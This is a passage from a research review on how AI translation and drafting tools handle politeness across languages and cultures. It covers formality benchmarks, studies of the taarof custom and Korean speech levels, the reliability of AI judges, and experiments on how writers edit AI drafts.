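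Role-play probably makes people more relaxed about errors than they would be with a real landlord, and the bilingual participants could sometimes work out what a bad translation meant, which most users could not do. Still, the interviews show that senders seldom get feedback. Participants learned how their messages had been translated only when a researcher who had both versions of the conversation showed them.

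### Newer translations and AI labels

Both studies used translation systems that are now about five years old or older, so their results are best read as describing those systems rather than current ones. Current language models write much clearer text, so the large loss of clarity in the email experiment should have shrunk, but it is less certain that the loss of tone has shrunk too.

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) used the language model GPT-4.5 to translate into Japanese five emails from American employees to a supervisor. In the emails, the employees asked for a deadline extension, declined an invitation to an evening event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for wrong data and expressed thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each email with three different prompts. The first prompt was only a request for a translation. The second specified that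 a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and that the tone should be suitably polite. The third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

With the first prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added *-san* or *-sama*, although Japanese business emails call for a family name and, ideally, a job title. It also kept the American habit of thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. With the second prompt, the model used family names and dropped the advance thanks, and with the third it used job titles and more self-deprecation. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the wording of requests did not become steadily more indirect.

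Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated the tone of the translations and how likely they would be to comply. Tenzer and colleagues conclude from both parts of the study that culturally tailored prompts can make a translation fit better. Any sender can mention in a prompt that the recipient is a Japanese supervisor. But two native speakers with expertise in Japanese business communication helped refine the study's prompts, and a sender who does not know the language or culture has no such help.

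Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten translation set-ups, including recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. All ten did best at preserving the literal meaning, worse at preserving the speaker's intent, and worst at fitting the relationship and the culture. In one case, an Indonesian speaker tells someone that they cannot change the past. Google Translate's Korean version used the formal hapsyo ending and passed only 2 of 23 checks because it was too cold for the moment. The same translation scored in the top quarter on a standard automatic measure of translation quality.

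In this test, small language models played the recipients and another model did the judging, so it shows that the translations still lose tone but not how people would react. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) reports that language models' translations drift towards neutral politeness and rarely contain the very polite or very impolite text that native writers sometimes produce. A heartfelt thank-you may therefore seem merely correct, and the recipient may conclude, without showing any reaction, that the sender was not especially grateful.

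Recipients today may also suspect that an AI wrote the message, whether or not it went through a translator. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted a sender less after learning that AI was involved, because they took it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. This looks like the opposite of the allowance readers made for non-native writers.

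Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, offer an explanation that covers rude messages too. They propose that an AI label makes any message weaker evidence about the sender's character. In their first study, 119 participants imagined receiving an apology or an accusation from a friend called John after a neighbourhood event went badly. ChatGPT had written all the messages, but only half the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. The researchers combined the two answers:

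*evidence of warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)*

Suppose a participant gives an unlabelled apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one. The result is 0.8, which is strong evidence that John is warm. If the label changes the answers to 6 and 4, the result drops to 0.6, closer to 0.5, which would mean the message is no evidence either way. In the participants' real answers, the label also made an apology weaker evidence of warmth, and it made an accusation weaker evidence of coldness. In a second study, which measured how warm the sender seemed, the label lowered the ratings for people who sent thanks or apologies, but not for people who bragged or blamed.

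On this account, a label would help a sender whose AI system had accidentally written something cold, because the recipient would read less into the coldness. The same label would hurt a sender whose apology came out well, and a sender who cannot read the message doesn't know which case applies.

Both of Khadpe and colleagues' studies used imagined situations, and the label said that AI had helped with the writing. A client in Seoul might judge a translation differently, because a sender who knows no Korean could not have written the message without help, whereas a friend who lets a chatbot write an apology is saving himself some effort.

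## Tests of how well language models handle politeness across cultures

A sender who cannot judge a message has to rely on the system that wrote it to get the politeness right. Researchers have tested two abilities, which roughly match Thomas's two kinds of failure. The first is grammatical, and involves producing the form the user asks for, such as the formal *Sie* or the hapsyo level. The second is social, and involves choosing behaviour that suits the situation without being told what that behaviour is. Models score much better on the grammar, at least in languages with a simple choice between formal and informal.

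### Producing a requested level of formality

*CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) is the usual test of form and predates ChatGPT. Professional translators translated English sentences that address someone as "you" into French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. They wrote a formal version of each sentence, then changed only what they had to in order to make it informal. In German, for example, "Could you provide your first name please?" became *Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?* in the formal version and *Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?* in the informal one. Annotators also marked the phrases that make each version formal or informal.

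The scoring is contrastive, meaning that a program compares a system's translation with both versions. If the translation contains a marked formal phrase and no marked informal one, the program counts it as formal, and it applies the reverse rule for informal. The score is

*matched accuracy = translations at the requested level / translations the program could classify*

Suppose a system is asked to translate 100 sentences formally, and the program classifies 60 of the translations as formal and 5 as informal. Matched accuracy is 60/65, or 92%, because it excludes the other 35 translations. Some of those may be neutral or use a formal phrase that the translators didn't. Others may mix *Sie* and *du* in one sentence, which a German reader would notice at once. When Nădejde and colleagues compared the program with human labels, about 90% of its classifications were right, but it identified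 only 64% of the translations that people had called formal or informal. For Japanese, the figures were 70% and 49%.

Those gaps hide errors. Professional translators also labelled 300 sentences from each of two commercial systems, which had not been told which formality level to use. They found inconsistent or wrongly missing formality markers in 24% of one system's Japanese output and 20% of the other's. The systems' defaults also varied widely. One wrote formal Japanese 29% of the time and the other 74%, while both wrote mostly informal Italian and mostly formal Hindi.

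Nădejde and colleagues then trained translation models on a few hundred labelled sentences per language. The models matched the requested formality 82% of the time on the kinds of conversation they had been trained on, and 73% of the time on call-centre conversations, which they had not been trained on. In the call-centre conversations, they matched 91% of formal requests but 54% of informal ones, and only 13% of informal requests in French. The models' general training text had biased them so strongly towards formality in several languages that requests for the informal version often failed.

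Those results describe small translation models from 2022. Marrese-Taylor, Wang and Matsuo (2023), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Formality-Controlled English-Japanese Machine Translation*, found that prompting a language model was a workable way to control Japanese formality, and choosing between formal and informal has since become easy for models. In a 2026 experiment in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B (2025) scored 95.0% on CoCoA-MT when the prompt named the register and 93.1% when it described the social situation without mentioning register. Guessing would give 50%. This helps senders, who can more easily say "she is my professor" than name a verb form. But the score still leaves out translations that the scoring program can't classify, and researchers continue to use it, for example in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026).

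### Korean speech levels and Japanese dialogue

Korean is harder because two of its common speech levels, hapsyo and haeyo, are both polite. Jeong and colleagues tested car assistants by telling eleven models to answer drivers at one of three levels. An answer passed only if every sentence used the assigned level.

| Model | Hapsyo (formal) | Haeyo (polite) | Hae (intimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 82% | 86% | 100% |
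| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 64% | 43% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B (2025) | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| HCX-007 (2025) | 24% | 22% | 75% |
| Average of all eleven | 65% | 47% | 85% |

LG's EXAONE and Naver's HCX-007 are Korean models, so local development did not guarantee success. In the full results, the five Korean models averaged 27% on haeyo, compared with 64% for the six non-Korean models.

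For someone writing to a client, the low scores are less serious than they sound. Models mostly confused haeyo with hapsyo, and the restaurant in Kim's delivery chats used both within a minute. A carmaker that wants its assistant to sound consistent has reason to count mixing them as a failure, but a client might not notice. Long answers are also more likely to fail under the pass rule. If a model gets each sentence right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a five-sentence answer passes only 77% of the time.

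Still, a sender who asks for hapsyo can't assume that the whole message will be in it. When a sender asks for the casual level for a friend, the better models nearly always use it, but they might not choose it unprompted.

In Japanese dialogue, a sentence can have the right verb endings and still sound wrong. In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, Fong and Hayashi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to translate casual and business conversations between Japanese and English. They added instructions to the prompt step by step, telling the model to keep the dialogue coherent, treat it as a business or casual conversation, and suit the translation to a Japanese or North American audience.

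In a sample of the results, unnatural style was the most common error, making up 46% of the errors in translations into Japanese and 26% in translations into English. The category included misplaced honorifics and other faults, such as turning the many Japanese ways of showing that one is listening into a repeated "yeah". The extra instructions hardly changed the mix of error types. They sometimes fixed a phrase, including a wrong honorific in a workplace conversation, but similar problems remained in other turns of the same conversation.

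Because the model is small and old, the experiment provides little evidence about what current systems can do. Its findings about measurement remain more relevant. COMET, a standard automatic score for translation quality, scored one translation lower than the plain prompt's version, although Fong and Hayashi thought it was better than even the human reference. For business conversations into Japanese, the average COMET score fell from 0.773 to 0.736 with the full set of instructions. The translations may have got worse, or the score may have penalised the adaptations the instructions asked for.

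### A taxi ride in Iran

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people say things they don't literally mean. They repeat offers after a refusal, decline things they want and play down compliments, so a list of verb endings would not help with it. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents TaarofBench, a test of taarof with 450 short role-plays that five native Persian speakers reviewed.

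Each role-play specifies a place, roles for the user and the model, some background and the user's opening line. It also includes a description of the expected reply, which the model doesn't see. In one, the user is a taxi driver in Iran and the model is the passenger. At the end of the ride the driver says, "Be my guest this time." Someone from outside Iran might thank the driver warmly and get out. An Iranian would take the offer as a ritual and insist on paying, so the model passes if it insists and fails if it accepts, however graciously. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given the expected reply and judged whether the model passed. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

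About 30% of the role-plays are situations where taarof would be out of place. In one, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who might seem disrespectful if they declined. Because of these cases, a model can't score well by refusing everything.

The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Sadr and colleagues also gave 30 of the role-plays to 33 people.

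| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 people from outside Iran | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers and no better than people with no Iranian background. Someone who doesn't know the culture may therefore miss a model's mistakes when reading its draft in English. A gracious acceptance of the taxi driver's offer, for example, would look right to most outsiders. The similar averages don't prove that outsiders and models missed the same cases, but some of the reasoning was the same, such as the argument that a man should pay for a woman.

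In a restaurant role-play, GPT-4o insisted on paying because its character was a man, although nobody had told it the character's gender. Taarof would call for insisting on paying regardless of gender, so the reply was correct but the reason was wrong. GPT-4o met taarof expectations in 43.6% of role-plays when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. A sender who saw only the successful replies to women would overestimate the model.

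The models did best with gifts, perhaps because an initial refusal is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette. They did worst with compliments and with making requests, which is the purpose of many business emails. Their replies were seldom rude in the ordinary sense. Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

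Every model did better when the prompts were written in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, while the two small models gained 11 to 13. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they didn't use when prompted in English, even when the prompt said the scene was in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran made little difference to these models' scores. A sender who knows no Persian could ask the system to translate a description of the situation into Persian first and work from that.

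Other experiments have found that the language of a conversation changes a model's style. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), AI buyers and sellers bargained in English and in Korean. Buyers softened 52% of their face-threatening acts in Korean and 45% in English, while sellers softened 12% in Korean and 4% in English. An AI judge did the labelling, and a change in style doesn't show that the new style is appropriate. The Persian test did measure appropriateness, and there more replies met the expectation.

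Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 taarof. They set aside 105 role-plays for testing and made sure that no scenario had variants in both the training and test sets. Before training, Llama 3 met the expectation in 37.2% of the test role-plays where taarof was expected. Putting twelve worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%, and fine-tuning (further training) on good replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Performance also improved where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse.

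The gain shows that a small model can learn a narrow custom from a few hundred examples. It is less clear how far the gain would extend to real conversations with Iranians. GPT-4 wrote variants of the scenarios, supplied some of the training replies and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4 accepts. Each role-play also requires only one reply, while real taarof runs over several turns.

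*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering only one very particular kind of interaction. This narrow test gives clear results, since insisting on the fare and accepting the ride are easy to tell apart, but its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can write a tactful complaint in Persian. The scores are also old, since all five models date from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still uses them as evidence of how "frontier models" handle etiquette.

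### English replies that people prefer

Results on the social side of politeness differ in English, where models have the most training text. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and models to comment on someone's performance, such as a piano piece or a presentation. The speaker privately rated the performance from zero to three hearts and wanted to be informative, kind, or both.

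In the first experiment, the speaker chose from eight phrases, from "was terrible" to "wasn't amazing". The larger models' choices correlated quite well with people's (0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B), though the correlation was only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When people wanted to be both honest and kind about a bad performance, they tended to choose "wasn't terrible", and so did the best-fitting open model. When the goal was only to inform, the models chose blunt phrases less often than people did. They also tended to pick the same phrase every time, while people's choices varied.

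In the second experiment, these three models and 156 people wrote their own comments. Another 156 people compared them and preferred the model's comment in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the speaker's goal was to be informative.

Yet the models overused negative politeness, which keeps a respectful distance through hedges and indirectness. They used it even where people would show warmth or interest. Zhao and Hawkins contrast "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with "I love your creativity here". The first is careful, but a friend hoping for encouragement might find it cold.

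The two findings are compatible. The evaluators picked the better of a couple of short comments on an imaginary recital, and a tactful, well-written comment will often win that comparison. They were not the pianist and didn't have years of earlier messages to compare it with. For a sender, the result suggests that a model's English is unlikely to strike a stranger as rude but may seem oddly reserved to someone close. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may differ.

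### Polite insults and public holidays

A sender also has to understand the replies, and a politely worded reply may be hostile. For example, when a guest turns up late at a barbecue restaurant, an annoyed friend might say that the visit of such a busy man shows the place great respect. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) call this mock politeness. Their paper, *The Mask of Civility*, tests whether six models can tell it from real politeness and open rudeness in Chinese conversations.

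DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 each classified 86% of the conversations correctly when given only a basic instruction, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1 and 72% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max. All were 2025 models or the latest versions then available. Adding definitions of the three categories raised Doubao's score to 91% but lowered GPT-5.1's to 78%. With both definitions and examples, every model scored between 83% and 88%. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of another model, Kimi K2, and found that it readily recognised open rudeness but sometimes mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness. Adding definitions made this mistake less common.

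The test used only 100 conversations, so a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The paper's conclusion that Chinese models do better than American ones is weak because of this small sample and because it rests on a single American model, which beat both of Alibaba's models when given the basic instruction. About 40 of the conversations were simulated, some of them written by AI, and these may exaggerate the sarcasm.

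Other tests of social judgement concern what to do rather than how to phrase it. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. Typical mistakes are scheduling work for a Dutch colleague on 27 April, which is King's Day, or bringing her white lilies, which Dutch people associate with mourning. An AI agent first proposes something awkward, and the model being tested passes this stage if it notices the problem unprompted. The agent then asks about the relevant custom. Finally, it makes a proposal that conflicts with local values, to test whether the model can reach its goal without causing offence.

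Wu and colleagues conclude that models have more cultural knowledge than they apply. Qwen3 32B (2025) is an example, since it detected 37% of the problems but identified the custom in 50% of cases when asked. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) showed the reverse, detecting 68% of the problems but identifying the custom in 53% of cases. Whatever the size of the gap, a sender can reduce it by asking directly, "Is there any reason this date or gift would be a problem in the Netherlands?" The sender can also look up the answer, which isn't possible with the tone of a Dutch sentence.

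### Conversations with hidden taboos

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where a simulated user reveals the facts gradually, because people rarely explain their whole situation in one message. The users come from ten East and Southeast Asian countries and 58 religious, ethnic or other groups within them. Each conversation has a hidden list of taboos and unsafe suggestions, which the model has to avoid using only what the user has said.

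In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony with a wedding hotel's manager. The hidden list includes burning incense indoors during a banquet and holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. The father says he will bring ritual items, and the assistant drafts a contract clause. He then has to point out that the assistant left out the fire risk from incense. The AI judge still gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4 each for honesty and harmlessness.

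Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 such conversations with each of 18 models, half in English and half in the local language. On average, the models avoided everything on the hidden list in 81% of conversations. GPT-5.4 (2026) had the highest rate at 91%, compared with 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and 68% for Mistral Small (2026). These rates cover more than politeness, since the lists also include advice to pay bribes or ignore safety rules. They don't measure whether a message was too stiff or too familiar.

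Using the local language helped less consistently than in the Persian test. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher on the five-point quality scale when the conversation was in the local language, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. Prompting in the recipient's language is therefore worth trying, but whether it helps depends on the model.

GPT-5 mini (2025) scored highest for quality, with 4.28 out of 5, ahead of the newer and larger GPT-5.4 with 4.11. GPT-5 mini also played every user and judged every conversation, so it may have favoured its own way of answering. Tan and colleagues addressed this by comparing its ratings with those of 42 people from the relevant regions. Its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of human raters were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

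That comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. A consensus of three people is steadier than any single rater, so almost any sensible judge will agree with it more closely than two individuals agree with each other. A margin of one point on a five-point scale is also generous. The people rated conversations in which the assistant had seen the hidden criteria, which makes serious mistakes rarer than in the benchmark itself. Tan and colleagues consider the judge good enough to compare models on average, but not to replace experts on what a culture accepts.

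CultureConverse tested the newest models of all these studies, but those models came out before GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. Current models may well score higher than any result above. Because the tests differ in language, task and scoring, the older results can't be extrapolated to estimate any improvement.

### When native speakers disagree

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which is easier to establish for grammar than for social judgement. The translators who labelled output for CoCoA-MT agreed closely on its formality, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But agreement can be lower even for grammar. On a similar scale, Jeong and colleagues' annotators reached 0.95 on whether answers were in hae, 0.80 for haeyo and 0.65 for hapsyo.

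Native speakers can disagree completely about whether an answer is appropriate. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate models' answers from 1, strongly inappropriate, to 5, fully appropriate. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. Most raters gave coherent reasons but applied different standards, and few had been careless. For example, an answer to a prompt requesting a Facebook post about the harms of the hijab was rated 5, 5 and 1. These 50 answers were chosen because the disagreement was extreme, and they concern religion and politics more than wording, but they show that different native speakers may give opposite judgments of the same text.

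Raters also disagree about how polite ordinary English is. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives examples of texts that a rater aged 50 or over found very polite but other raters did not. In TaarofBench, native speakers' replies did not match the expected behaviour 18% of the time. Some of those replies may have been careless, and some may have been acceptable to other Iranians. The benchmark took its expectations from academic and cultural references, so they can go out of date as customs change.

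Test makers have dealt with disagreement in different ways. The Japanese test in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which includes questions on choosing honorifics, drops any item with an agreement score below 0.6. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy but removes the situations in which a sender would most need advice. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues instead argue for "subjective correctness" in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), and had raters from different cultures judge conversational style.

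A benchmark would help senders more if it reported the spread of opinion instead of a single label. If seven out of ten Korean readers accept a draft and three find it cold, a benchmark that uses the majority view will mark the draft correct. A sender writing to one client would want to know about the minority view, because that client might share it.

National labels also hide differences within a country. For questions about values, Wu and colleagues chose survey statements that more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed with, so up to one in five may have disagreed. Tan and colleagues used a finer division, into 58 groups, and GPT-5 mini's quality scores were lower for some minorities, such as Tamil Hindus in Southeast Asia. But even a correct description of a group may not fit the client. *PragAlign* (2026), a system that helps users reply to messages in Chinese and Japanese, works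 from facts such as the relationship and the urgency instead of inferring the right reply from a cultural label.

### AI judges of politeness

Consulting people is slow and expensive, so most of these tests use an AI model to mark the answers. That model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the answers, as often happens on other tasks.

Jeong and colleagues found this with Korean speech levels. They compared eight candidate judges with human annotators before choosing three. On their own, the judges agreed with people 69% of the time and did worst on hapsyo, which they confused with haeyo, as did the models being tested. People had accepted 21 of the 54 hapsyo samples, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 39% of the time. Three of the eight judges scored exactly 39% on these samples, and GPT-5 mini, one of the judges chosen, scored 48%.

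A simple rule that rejects sentence endings belonging to another level raised average agreement from 69% to 94%, and GPT-5 mini's agreement on hapsyo to 100%. A sender who can't read Korean could apply part of the rule by checking whether any sentences end in the syllable 요 (*yo*), which marks haeyo and doesn't belong in hapsyo. The rule doesn't help the sender decide whether hapsyo suits the client.

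No such rule exists for the rest of politeness. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a model's judgements of which features make a sentence polite. They agreed with it about plain signals such as "please" and "thank you", but thought it gave too much weight to hedges such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you". The model also took "we" as a sign of solidarity in a sentence where the word referred to an institution. Zhao and Hawkins found that models overuse hedges, so an AI judge may give them good marks for doing so.

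A model judges politeness better when it is given the relevant norm. GPT-4 could mark taarof replies well because it had the expected behaviour to compare them with, while Polite Guard, which had only the text, rated many replies as polite that an Iranian would find wrong. A sender who asks a chatbot "Is this polite?" usually gives it only the text.

Sometimes the missing information is what the speaker privately thinks. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used an AI judge to sort sentences by Brown and Levinson's strategies. The judge matched the researchers' labels on 91% of 43 sentences that had been rewritten to show a particular strategy and on which both researchers agreed, but on only 70% of 135 comments from Zhao and Hawkins's experiment. It correctly labelled all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of the 14 hints. One hint was "It was interesting", from a speaker who privately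 gave the performance zero out of three. Only the human annotators had that rating, and without it nobody could be sure that the remark was a criticism. A sender who asks a chatbot to check a message therefore needs to include what they really think and how much of that they want the reader to pick up.

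## Experiments on what writers do with AI drafts in an unfamiliar style

A sender who knows the recipient's language and customs can correct an AI draft whose tone is wrong, but may not bother to. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) measured how much people change a draft written in a style foreign to them. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees wrote emails in their own language to a supervisor.

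### Direct and apologetic drafts

Each participant wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor of several years. In one they asked for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, in another they disagreed with a change to a project's data collection, and in the third they turned down extra work. All three emails are face-threatening acts toward someone with power over the writer.

Participants wrote the first email without AI. For the second and third, they could press a button to get an AI draft, then edit it or ignore it. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic. The researchers varied the order of the drafts and the situations. Participants had to confirm that they wanted to send each email to their boss. In the wedding request, the direct draft describes missing the event as "truly not an option for me". The indirect draft contains five apologies, including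 one for "this selfish request".

To measure style, Sakai and colleagues used the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context communication, which puts the meaning into the words, and high-context communication, which leaves more for the reader to infer. They listed 20 kinds of high-context marker. Eight are signs of indirectness, such as hedges and rhetorical questions, and twelve soften an imposition, such as apologies, thanks and offers of an easy way to refuse. A bilingual coder counted the markers in each email:

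*score = 100 × number of markers / number of words*

A 120-word email with nine markers scores 7.5. Without AI, Japanese participants scored significantly higher than Americans, mainly because they used more apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely". The table shows how the scores changed with each draft and how much of the final email came from the draft.

| Participants and draft | Average shift from their own email | Share of final email's words from the draft |
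|---|---|---|
| Japanese, direct draft | −3.70 | 86.9% |
| Japanese, indirect draft | +0.23 | 90.4% |
| American, direct draft | −0.53 | 94.5% |
| American, indirect draft | +4.90 | 93.7% |

Both groups shifted far more when the draft's style was foreign to them. They kept most of the text of either draft. Japanese participants kept significantly less of the direct draft than of the other, a difference of about five words in a 150-word email. Americans kept about the same share of both.

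These figures cover only the participants who generated both drafts, who were 96.6% of the Japanese and 64.0% of the Americans. The analysis therefore excluded the Americans most reluctant to use AI, one of whom wanted to write "from how I really felt".

### Why the foreign draft caused a larger shift

Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts have more influence on writers. But the larger shift does not show that people gave in more easily to a foreign style. Suppose a writer working alone would score *b*, the draft scores *d*, and a share *r* of the final email comes from the draft. If the remaining words are in the writer's usual style, the final score is *rd + (1 − r)b*, which gives

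*shift = r(d − b)*

In an invented example, a direct draft scores 5 for indirectness and an indirect draft scores 10. Without a draft, a Japanese writer would score 9.5 and an American 5.5, and both keep 90% of any draft they receive. The direct draft shifts the Japanese writer's email by 0.9 × (5 − 9.5), or −4.05, and the indirect draft shifts it by 0.9 × (10 − 9.5), or +0.45. For the American, the shifts are −0.45 and +4.05. The foreign draft has nine times the effect of the familiar one, even though the writers keep the same share of both, because it starts nine times further from the writer's own style.

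Another result fits this explanation. Among the participants, each additional marker per 100 words in the unaided email lowered the later shift by 0.93, close to the formula's prediction of *r*, which averaged about 0.91. This is weak confirmation because chance would produce a similar figure. Someone whose first email happened to contain many apologies would probably use fewer in the next, with or without AI.

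Because both groups kept similar shares of the drafts, the formula predicts a similar gap in both countries between emails based on the direct draft and those based on the indirect one. The gap was 5.43 points for Americans but only 3.93 for Japanese participants, and the small difference in retention cannot explain that. Japanese participants may have used their few edits to repair the tone, for example by adding apologies to the direct draft. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email to a superior that is too blunt has worse social consequences in Japan than one that is too polite has in the United States. Translation is another possible cause, because the researchers translated the drafts between English and Japanese and scored the Japanese emails in English.

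A better test of whether people resist a foreign style would compare the final email with both the draft and the writer's unaided email. The comparison could show how far the edits moved the draft back toward the writer's own style.

### Other limits of the experiment

The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 54 drafts for nine situations, using prompts in English and Japanese. For contrast, they picked the situation with the widest gap in scores for each type of email and used its highest-scoring (indirect) and lowest-scoring (direct) drafts. All the direct drafts they used came from English prompts and all the indirect ones from Japanese prompts. Across all 54 drafts, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 and those from English prompts 7.75. Someone who prompts in their own language will therefore usually get a draft closer to their own culture's style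 than the unfamiliar drafts in the experiment.

One person did all the counting. Automated checks caught inconsistencies, but without a second coder, it is unclear how much the counts depend on that person's judgement. The coder consulted the Japanese originals while scoring the translations, but the list has no marker for speech levels or honorific verbs in general, so a Japanese email could become less formal in ways a supervisor would notice without its score changing.

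Retention is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores deletions. An American who cut every apology from the indirect draft and added nothing would still have 100% retention. But the Americans' scores shifted a lot, which shows that they mostly left such phrases in.

The count also doesn't measure whether an email suits its reader. "I hope this email finds you well" counts as a high-context marker, although it is a stock opening in American business email. No supervisors read the emails, so the experiment measured the change in style but not any harm it might do.

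### Writers who could judge the tone

The participants could read every word and wrote to a kind of reader they knew from work. They still changed little in the drafts, perhaps because they did not notice the foreign style or did not mind it.

Their later answers suggest that many did not mind the unfamiliar style. When asked which draft felt more natural, 22% of Americans chose the indirect one and 40% found both equally natural. Among Japanese participants, 19% chose the direct draft and 23% found both equally natural. But preference is a hard way to explain some of what people left in. One American's email to the boss opened with "Thank you for your hard work", a literal translation of a routine Japanese office greeting that is odd to write to an American supervisor.

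Whether the AI offers a complete draft or single sentences probably matters as well. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 Americans answer letters from the public as if they worked for a legislator. When GPT-3, an early language model, provided complete drafts, 76% of the final text came from the AI, compared with 51% when it suggested single sentences. People given complete drafts sent about a quarter of them unedited and threw out only 2 of 120. They also took about half as long as people without AI, which is a good reason to use a draft but leaves little time to check its tone.

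People change more when they edit specifically for style, but they don't remove all of the AI's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, to sound like themselves. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". The researchers compared styles using a model built to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's unaided writing, but they remained closer to the AI's style. Participants nevertheless rated their edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their own style.

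Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could come from how style was measured. The model may pick up features that writers don't consider part of their style, and it compared edited texts with unaided ones written for different tasks. But someone editing a draft for an unfamiliar reader would have a harder task, because they would have to match the style of a culture they do not know instead of their own.

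### Writers with less ability to judge

Sakai and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how people edit a draft whose tone they can't judge, because everyone in it wrote in their own language and had the relevant knowledge. If people who can judge the tone keep around 90% of a draft, people who can't seem likely to change even less, although the Americans in the experiment had little room to change less than they did. But uncertainty might also make people more careful. A sender who knows they can't judge a Japanese email might ask a colleague, request another version or write in English.

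Someone who cannot read the output at all can't realistically edit it by hand. They will send the draft as it is unless something makes them realise they should ask for another.

People writing in a second language offer a partial comparison. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people wrote English emails using phrases of up to four words suggested by GPT-2, an older model. With suggestions available, emails averaged about 46 words, of which 21.4 were suggested words when the writer was a non-native speaker and 14.5 when the writer was a native speaker. Both groups altered about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted. The non-native speakers may have trusted the suggestions too much, or they may have had more use for them.

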